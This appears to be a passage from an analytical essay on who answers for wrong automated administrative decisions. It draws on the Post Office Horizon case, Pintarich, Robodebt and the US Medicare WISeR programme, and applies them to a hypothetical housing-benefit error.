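The judge found that software faults had caused discrepancies in branch accounts many times. Even the Post Office's own expert accepted that there was strong evidence of at least 12 faults with lasting effects on the accounts. The version used from 2000 to 2010 was "not remotely robust", and its successor's reliability was questionable. Both sides' experts agreed that the version introduced in 2017 was relatively robust, but this was not evidence about the earlier years.

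Staff at Fujitsu, the software's supplier, could also insert, edit or delete transaction data from outside the branch, without the subpostmaster's knowledge or consent. Fujitsu's chief architect for Horizon confirmed that an inserted transaction could look as though the subpostmaster had made it. This remote access had been very controversial before the trial, but Fujitsu's witnesses eventually accepted that a former employee, Richard Roll, had described it correctly. Until about 2017, Fujitsu lacked proper records of how its staff used their most powerful access rights. An investigator who found a subpostmaster's name on an entry therefore could not always rule out that somebody else had made it.

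Horizon's audit store was a better source. It recorded what happened in a branch, including every keystroke, in a form that people could read but were not supposed to change. The experts agreed that the Post Office did not consult the full audit data before it decided how to handle a discrepancy. It relied on management systems such as Credence, which did not record every keystroke and whose timestamps differed by an hour from Fujitsu's. In 2011 the accountancy firm Ernst & Young found that several users, some of them with generic accounts, could change Credence reports without a documented request or approval, including reports that the Post Office might use as evidence.

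The two sources differed over a payment at the Lepton branch. In October 2012 a customer paid a telephone bill of £76.09 there, and the payment was then reversed. Credence attributed the reversal to the subpostmaster, and the Post Office demanded the money. He paid but denied having made the reversal, and brought in a forensic accountant. A Fujitsu engineer checked the audit data and found that the subpostmaster was right. The judge observed that the error would not have been discovered if the subpostmaster had simply paid and not pursued the matter.

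The Post Office argued that it would be disproportionate to open the audit store for every correction to branch accounts. In many years there were more than 100,000 corrections. Fujitsu also charged for requests above an annual allowance, reportedly hundreds of pounds each. The judge agreed that routine corrections didn't need the audit data, but held that the Post Office should consult it whenever there was a serious dispute, and certainly before a prosecution, suspension or dismissal. The same rule would work for a benefits office, which can handle most questions from the e-file and open the full logs when someone contests who did what.

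The subpostmasters could do little of this themselves. They could see their transaction logs for only 42 days, later 60, and had to print them on long till rolls. To find the cause of a shortfall, they often needed help from the Post Office, which depended on Fujitsu to diagnose it.

The closing codes on Fujitsu's internal support tickets also sometimes pointed to the wrong cause. Support staff would conclude that user error could not explain a problem, then close the ticket with a code that suggested user error. Anyone who counted the codes would have blamed the subpostmasters too often. The judge rejected statistics based on the codes and relied on the text of the tickets.

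Mr Latif, a subpostmaster who had trained others for the Post Office, testified that £2,000 had vanished during a transfer between two terminals. The Post Office answered that this could not happen if he had followed the correct steps. The judge compared its denials to "maintaining that the earth is flat".

Parliament passed the Post Office (Horizon System) Offences Act in May 2024, which quashed the convictions it covers. The Horizon case concerned prosecutions and contract claims, so it applies to administrative decisions only by analogy. But a benefits office has the same problem attributing entries if its software supplier can write to the database. Before it blames A for an entry, the office should ask the supplier who else could have made it under A's account, and check the answer against a log that those people could not alter.

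### The presumption that computers work

In criminal cases in England and Wales, courts presume that a computer was working correctly unless there is evidence to the contrary. Section 69 of the Police and Criminal Evidence Act 1984 previously required the party relying on computer evidence to show that the computer was working properly. SCL's *Use of computer evidence in court to be interrogated* (2025) traces the present position to a 1999 Act that removed this requirement.

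The presumption saves time when nobody disputes a routine printout. In a case like Horizon, it disadvantages the accused, because the accuser or its supplier holds the logs that contain evidence of a fault. A subpostmaster whose own access ended after 42 days had little chance of finding that evidence.

On 21 January 2025 the Ministry of Justice issued a call for evidence, *Use of evidence generated by software in criminal proceedings* (2025), asking for views on reform. The research project PROBabLE Futures (2025) replied that both section 69 and the presumption that replaced it were outdated. The call has closed, but the law does not appear to have changed, so the presumption still seems to apply in December 2026.

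## Deciding who answers for the decision

The reconstructed timeline of the housing-benefit case leads to caseworker A, team leader B, the objections officer and the officials who specified the income rule. A software firm programmed that rule. Which of them has to answer for the missing 150 euros a month depends on who is asking and what the asker can do about it.

### Four kinds of responsibility

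Legal attribution determines whose decision the notice is. Normally it is the authority's, so the recipient can challenge it without finding out who made the mistake. Public bodies are often also the ones who owe compensation. Under Article 34 of Germany's Basic Law, the state or other public body pays for an official's breach of duty and can reclaim the money from the official only in cases of intent or gross negligence.

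Disciplinary responsibility depends on whether the individual official breached a duty, so a court may annul B's notice even though B did nothing that deserves a reprimand. Under Section 36 of Germany's Civil Servant Status Act, which covers state and municipal civil servants, an official who doubts that an order is lawful must tell the immediate superior. If the superior insists and the doubts remain, the official must go one level higher, and is free of responsibility if that person confirms the order too. A's question in the chat was only the start of such an objection, but without the chat A could not show that the question was asked.

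Ministers are politically responsible to parliament for how their departments work, including mistakes they knew nothing about. Parliament can criticise ministers, cut a programme's budget or force them out, but it does not recalculate individual benefit awards.

A software supplier mostly answers to the authority, under their contract. The recipient has no contract with the supplier, and the EU's new Product Liability Directive would not help. It treats software as a product, and member states must apply it to products that reach the market after 9 December 2026. But it covers death, injury, damaged property and lost data, not a benefit that is 150 euros too low. The European Commission had also proposed a directive on AI liability, but announced in February 2025 that it would withdraw the proposal.

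### Many hands, and the move from caseworkers to designers

The political theorist Dennis Thompson described the problem of many hands in *Moral Responsibility of Public Officials* (1980), in which so many officials contribute to a government's decisions that it is hard, even in principle, to say who is morally responsible for the result. In the housing-benefit case, the recipient gets too little, and everyone involved has an excuse that is at least partly true. The designers expected officials to notice unusual income. A asked B, and B trusted an official register. The tax office reported what the employer had paid, and the software firm built what the authority ordered.

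Thompson thought people should answer for their own contributions, unless they could not have known better or had no real choice. He found it unsatisfactory to blame whoever is at the top or to blame everyone collectively. Bovens's *Analysing and Assessing Accountability* lists four options for a forum when many people contributed to a decision: it can hold responsible the organisation as a single body, its head, every member equally, or each person in proportion to their contribution. Only the last option requires a record of who did what, and it is also the fairest to A.

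Using software changes whose contribution to a decision matters most. Mark Bovens and Stavros Zouridis traced this change in Dutch student grants and traffic fines in *From Street-Level to System-Level Bureaucracies* (2002). In a street-level bureaucracy, officials meet people and have considerable freedom to judge each case. In a screen-level bureaucracy, they enter data into forms, and the software largely determines the result. In a system-level bureaucracy, nobody handles ordinary cases, and the remaining staff design and maintain the system, manage the process or answer questions from the public.

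Bovens and Zouridis argue that when law is turned into software, discretion, the freedom to choose between lawful options, passes to the system designers, legal policy staff and IT experts who do the work. A programmer can't write a rule for "regular income" until someone has decided what it means. A designer who gets this wrong affects every recipient, not just one as a caseworker would. The designer's role is in this way much like a legislator's, although no parliament votes on the code. Bovens and Zouridis therefore want the rules in such systems to be open to outside scrutiny, and officials to remain available for cases of hardship.

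In their examples, people had written every rule of the procedure. With a language model, the supplier that trained it or whoever wrote the instruction for its summaries may make part of the choice. Discretion still moves away from the caseworker, but it may also move outside the authority.

### The Austrian dispute over the responsible human

In Austria, lawyers, digital rights campaigners and business argued in 2026 over who should answer for a notice that no official has approved. ÖRAK, the bar association, commented on the ministerial draft on 24 April. It did not insist that a human approve every automated notice, but it wanted a human to bear final responsibility and objected that the draft attributed such decisions only to "the authority". It asked how a court would examine fault if someone claimed damages. The later bill still attributed the decisions to the authority.

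Under Austria's Official Liability Act, a claimant does not have to name a particular official. They can instead prove that the damage can only have come from an unlawful act by someone acting for the public body. Somebody must still have been at fault, so where no official handled the case, the court would have to look at the people who tested, approved and monitored the system. The claim might well fail if the system's own file doesn't show what those people knew.

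Kneidinger and Lohninger (2026) wrote the comments of the group epicenter.works, *KI in der Verwaltung, Allgemeine Verwaltungsverfahrensgesetz, Verwaltungsstrafgesetz, Änderung (89/ME)*. They wanted a human official to make the final decision as a rule, with full automation only in narrow, standardised exceptions. They also wanted an independent body to examine every system before its first use, which would make the examiners answerable as well.

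Jochen Danninger of the Austrian Economic Chamber, WKÖ (2026), said that bureaucracy costs Austrian firms 21.1 billion euros a year and that the amendment would mainly speed up simple, standardised mass procedures. State Secretary Pröll had described the same narrow use. The day after WKÖ's statement, epicenter.works (2026) replied that the bill contains no such restriction.

The two sides disagree less than they seem to, because attributing a decision to the authority causes few problems when the decision comes from a fixed formula that identifiable officials approved. ÖRAK's objection is stronger for machine learning, which the bill also permits.

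### A named person, or a moral crumple zone

The best argument for naming a person is that a forum can question them. B can explain why the figure seemed right and why nobody asked for a payslip, which a formula can't do. An official who expects such questions will probably read more carefully.

It is easy to add a name to a case file, but it may be the wrong one. *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), by the anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish, describes how the human nearest to an automated system can take the blame for a failure despite having had little control. This protects the reputation of the technology and the organisation behind it, much as a car's crumple zone protects the driver by taking the force of a crash. One of Elish's examples is the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant. A valve had stuck open, but the light in the control room showed only that the system had sent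 the command to close it. Much of the early blame fell on the operators who had relied on the light.

B is in a similar position if the office expects 40 approvals in ten minutes. The authority can then blame B, although nobody has checked the notices.

The last human can still be at fault. In the reconstructed case, B heard A's doubt, could have asked for the payslip and chose not to. It is fair to blame B for that choice, but not for an income rule that B had no power to change. A forum can separate the two if the file records what B saw, how much time B had and what B could change. If the file has only B's name, B is more likely to become a crumple zone.

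### Does a decision need a mind?

Courts have also had to consider whether a decision exists at all if the official behind it never made up their mind. The leading Australian case is *Pintarich v Deputy Commissioner of Taxation* (2018). Pintarich owed tax and interest. In December 2014 an official entered some information into a template, and the computer produced a letter stating that the tax office agreed to accept a lump sum of 839,115.43 Australian dollars, which included an estimated interest charge. Pintarich paid. The tax office later demanded the rest of the interest, saying it had never agreed to waive it.

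Two of the three judges of the Full Federal Court sided with the tax office. In their view, a decision normally requires both a mental process of reaching a conclusion and an outward expression of it. The letter was an outward expression, but the official had never considered whether to waive the interest, so there was no decision to bind the office. The majority thought the circumstances were unusual and did not expect the ruling to cast doubt on many other computer-generated letters.

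Justice Kerr dissented, writing that the "legal conception of what constitutes a decision cannot be static" because technology had changed how authorities decide. Kerr also thought it would undermine administrative law if an authority could issue something that looked like a decision and then disown it by pointing to what an official had been thinking. The High Court refused permission to appeal, so the majority's view stands.

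The dissent seems stronger from the recipient's point of view. Pintarich could read the tax office's letter but could not tell whether anyone had thought about it. The recipient would face the same problem if the housing-benefit office sent a letter granting 560 euros and later said that nobody had meant it. The majority has a point too, since an authority should not lose a large sum whenever someone picks the wrong template. A power to correct errors, with protection for people who relied on the letter, would deal with such mistakes more fairly than declaring that the letter was never a decision.

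Taken literally, the majority's test would also mean that fully automated decisions do not count as decisions. Several Australian statutes avoid this result through a legal fiction. Section 6A of the Social Security (Administration) Act 1999, for example, lets the head of the department arrange for computer programs to make decisions, and treats those decisions as the head's own even though the head has never seen the case.

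Reform has been slow. The Attorney-General's Department began consulting on a general framework for automated decisions in November 2024. From 10 December 2026, privacy law will require federal agencies and many businesses to describe in their privacy policies the significant decisions that computer programs make, or substantially help to make, using personal information. Neither step changes the test in *Pintarich*.

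### Robodebt

The government began that consultation because of Robodebt, a scheme that Australia's Department of Human Services ran from 2015 to 2019 to recover overpaid benefits. The scheme shows what can happen when an authority accepts a decision as its own but the people behind the rule do not answer for it in time.

Benefit recipients reported their income every two weeks, and the law based each payment on that fortnight's income. The tax office had only annual figures. When the two did not match, the scheme divided the annual income by 26 and treated the result as the person's income for every fortnight.

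Take an invented person who earned 2,000 dollars a fortnight for half a year, then lost the job and correctly claimed unemployment benefit for the other 13 fortnights. The annual income was 26,000 dollars, and

26,000 / 26 = 1,000 dollars a fortnight.

Under the income test of 2016, the benefit fell by 50 cents for each dollar of income between 104 and 254 dollars, and by 60 cents for each dollar above that. An income of 1,000 dollars therefore reduced it by

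0.50 × 150 + 0.60 × 746 = 522.60 dollars.

Over 13 fortnights, the scheme would produce a debt of $6,793.80, although the person owed nothing. In many cases the department added a 10% recovery fee. Michigan's MiDAS system made the same kind of error with quarterly wages.

The department was legally required to establish that a debt existed, but in practice the scheme also shifted the burden of proof to recipients. Officials had previously checked such mismatches themselves and could ask employers for details. Now the department asked recipients to confirm or correct the figures, in some cases with payslips from years earlier. If they did not reply or no longer had payslips, it used the average.

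Officials knew about the legal problem before the scheme began. In late 2014, lawyers in the Department of Social Services, which was responsible for the policy, advised that averaging did not fit the legislation. A briefing for the minister, Scott Morrison, mentioned that the law might have to change. The proposal that went to Cabinet in 2015 left out that warning and did not explain that the scheme relied on averaging. In 2018 a law firm, Clayton Utz, gave the department a draft opinion that averaging was unlawful, which the department left as a draft. The government did not stop using averages alone until November 2019, after the Solicitor-General gave the same advice in September.

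The government received other warnings. From 2017, members of the Administrative Appeals Tribunal, including Terry Carney, set aside debts based on averaging. The department did not appeal, so the rulings bound nobody else, and the tribunal did not publish decisions at that level. Colleen Taylor, a compliance officer, told her superiors that the scheme was raising debts people did not owe. In November 2019, the government conceded a Federal Court case brought by Deanna Amato, and the court declared her debt invalid.

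By the first class-action settlement, in 2021, the government had raised about 1.76 billion dollars in unlawful debts against some 433,000 people. It cancelled the debts, refunded what people had paid and paid a further 112 million dollars in that settlement. The mothers of two young men who had taken their own lives after receiving debt demands later gave evidence to a Royal Commission, a public inquiry with power to compel witnesses.

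Its report, by the former judge Catherine Holmes, appeared in July 2023 and made findings about individuals as well as departments. Holmes found that Morrison had allowed Cabinet to be misled, a finding he rejects. She found that Kathryn Campbell, the head of the Department of Human Services, had known that the Cabinet proposal was misleading and stayed silent. Campbell had called the omission an oversight. Holmes also found that officials had misled the Commonwealth Ombudsman, who investigated the scheme in 2017. The report's 57 recommendations included standards for documenting important decisions and discussions, and a legal framework for automated decisions.

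Personal consequences came late. In September 2024, the Australian Public Service Commission reported that 12 current and former officials, including Campbell and her successor, Renée Leon, had breached their code of conduct a total of 97 times. It could not sanction those who had already left. In June 2024, the National Anti-Corruption Commission declined to investigate six people whom Holmes had referred to it. Its inspector criticised how it had reached that decision, and in February 2025 the commission announced that it would investigate them after all. In September 2025, the government agreed, subject to court approval, to pay the victims another 475 million dollars, which will come from taxpayers and not from the people who approved the scheme.

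A complete file on the invented person would have contained the annual figure, its division by 26 and a note that the department had no income evidence for any single fortnight. Files like this would have made the error obvious to recipients, and many more of them might have contested their debts. But the tribunal members found the error without such a file, and the scheme continued.

A complete file on the scheme would have mattered more. With the 2014 advice next to each draft of the Cabinet proposal, a reader could have seen which version dropped the warning and who changed it. The Ombudsman could have checked the department's account against the file in 2017, more than two years before the scheme ended. But the file would not have made averaging lawful or forced anyone to act. The department already had the advice, but no forum that could act on it had seen it.

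### Contractors in the Medicare programme

In Robodebt, civil servants designed the rule. A US programme that began on 1 January 2026 gives private companies much of the decision on whether to cover selected treatments under Medicare, the public health insurance for people over 65 and some people with disabilities. Under this programme, the Wasteful and Inappropriate Service Reduction Model (WISeR), six technology companies use AI and clinicians to make these judgements in six states. The Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services (CMS), the federal agency that runs Medicare, plans to continue the programme until the end of 2031.

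A doctor can ask for approval before the treatment. If the company refuses and the doctor goes ahead anyway, the regional contractor that handles Medicare claims must reject the bill. If the doctor does not ask first, the company reviews the bill before payment, and the contractor follows its conclusion. In *U.S. Department of Health and Human Services, Centers for Medicare & Medicaid* (2026), a legal decision of 12 May, Congress's audit office, GAO, found that the programme "effectively transfers decision-making authority" to the companies. GAO concluded that CMS should have submitted the programme to Congress. It did not rule on who is liable for a wrong refusal, although by its account the company makes the decision and the contractor formally rejects the bill.

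In its defense, CMS cites its requirement that a licensed clinician review every refusal, and it says it will audit the companies. According to The Dispute Index's *EFF challenges Medicare's WISeR safeguards; CMS cites clinician review* (2026), the Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital rights group, questions whether reviewers have enough time and authority to override the software. The review also depends on what the software shows the clinician. The Ohio company has "tuned AI to find specific information across submitted charts", according to Innovaccer's *CMS WISeR Model* (2026). If the AI overlooks a page and the clinician reads only what the AI found, the refusal has the same flaw as the summary that missed the recipient's payslip.

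The refusal letter may not tell the patient who made the decision. Under CMS's *WISeR Participant Guide* (2026), a refusal of prior approval must contain, among other things, a detailed explanation, a tracking number and instructions for trying again, but the guide doesn't list the clinician's name or whether AI took part. Companies must keep the documents needed for an appeal, and when they review a bill, they must also send the review log to the regional contractor. But a formal appeal is possible only after the doctor has provided the treatment, submitted the bill and had it rejected. Few patients will want to risk a rejected bill for an expensive procedure.

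According to the same guide, CMS pays the companies a basic rate of 25% of what Medicare typically spends on the treatment in that area for each refusal that qualifies. If Medicare typically spends 4,000 dollars, the company can earn up to 1,000 dollars for refusing, before adjustments, and nothing for approving. A company with low quality scores loses only 5–10% of its payment, according to EFF, so in this example it would still keep at least 900 dollars. CMS does not pay for refusals that the company reverses within the time limit, and it takes the money back after a successful appeal. These rules protect against errors that someone contests, but they leave an incentive to refuse where doctors are likely to give up.

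Most of what outsiders know about the contracts comes from a Freedom of Information Act lawsuit that EFF filed against CMS in March 2026. EFF has published the contracts with all six companies, which set out the companies' duties and the grounds on which CMS may act against them. It released about 1,000 pages in September, and *New Records Obtained by EFF Expose More Problems with Medicare's AI Experiment* (Cohen and Guariglia, 2026) announced over 800 more in October.

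The letters in the later batch show how a supplier answers to an authority in practice. Hanson reports in *AI Companies Stand to Gain From Medicare Savings as Patients Fear Care Cuts* that CMS confronted four of the six companies between January and March. Genzeon had 459 cases waiting for a decision letter. Zyter had sent no decision letters, and replied that its problems were technical and had not affected the clinical reviews. Virtix had sent blank or incomplete letters, and CMS questioned its pattern of refusals. CMS threatened to withhold payment from Innovaccer because the company's online portal was late. The law firm Parker Poe (2026) reports that CMS also required a corrective action plan from Virtix for missing the 72-hour deadline.

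CMS was therefore holding its suppliers to account, but mostly over deadlines and paperwork. A blank letter also fails to give reasons, though, so the patient can't learn what to contest. As Hanson points out, the letters do not establish that patients lost care they needed. The records EFF obtained contain complaints from doctors who say delays left patients in pain. They also show that two companies refused over 20,000 requests in three months, though it's impossible to tell from that number alone how many refusals were wrong.

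CMS bears some of the responsibility. About a month before the launch, Innovaccer warned that its software lacked functions and had not been fully tested. It planned to approve every request automatically until the software was ready, and said that CMS had left it no alternative by refusing to postpone the start. If an untested system had caused wrong decisions, CMS could hardly have blamed the company alone. This is the main difficulty with making suppliers share responsibility. They know their software best and can correct a fault for every customer at once, so it is reasonable to make them pay for faults they hid or failed to fix. But the authority chooses the supplier, the payment formula and the starting date, and no contract should let it pass on responsibility for those choices.

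Congress, the political forum, has so far left the programme running. In July the Senate voted 46–50 against taking up a resolution to repeal it.

### The housing-benefit case under each position

The table shows who, on each view, should answer for the wrong notice. The third column covers the case where the system sent the notice overnight without involving A or B.

| Who should answer | A and B handled the case | The system decided alone | Whom this view overlooks |
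|---|---|---|---|
| A named person for every decision | B, who approved the notice | An official whom the law would have to designate | The officials who chose the register's figure |
| The authority as a whole | The authority, which corrects the benefit and pays the arrears | The authority, in the same way | Everyone who could have prevented the mistake |
| Whoever approved the system | The officials who approved rule version 3.2 | The same officials | B, who dismissed A's doubt, and the objections officer |
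| The supplier as well | The software firm, if it departed from the specification or hid a fault | The software firm, on the same conditions | The authority's own choice of rule |

These views conflict only if the same answer has to apply in every forum. If the court corrects the benefit in September, after seven payments that were each 150 euros too low, the authority owes the recipient 1,050 euros. The recipient should get that money without having to prove who was at fault.

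Within the authority, the officials who approved version 3.2 have the most to explain, because their rule affects every recipient with a bonus. If the test with a one-off payment of 500 euros failed and they approved the rule anyway, they knew about the error. If nobody ran such a test, they have to explain why. B, not these officials, should answer for B's reply in the chat, though B is less responsible if the office gave B 15 seconds for each notice. A raised the doubt and followed a superior's instruction, so there is little reason to discipline A.

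The objections officer had the complaint and more time than B, and could have found the bonus by asking for one document. The software firm built what the authority specified, so it is not responsible unless the contract required it to warn about the register field. In the overnight version, A and B are no longer responsible, and nobody else is unless the authority has named an official to deal with unusual cases.
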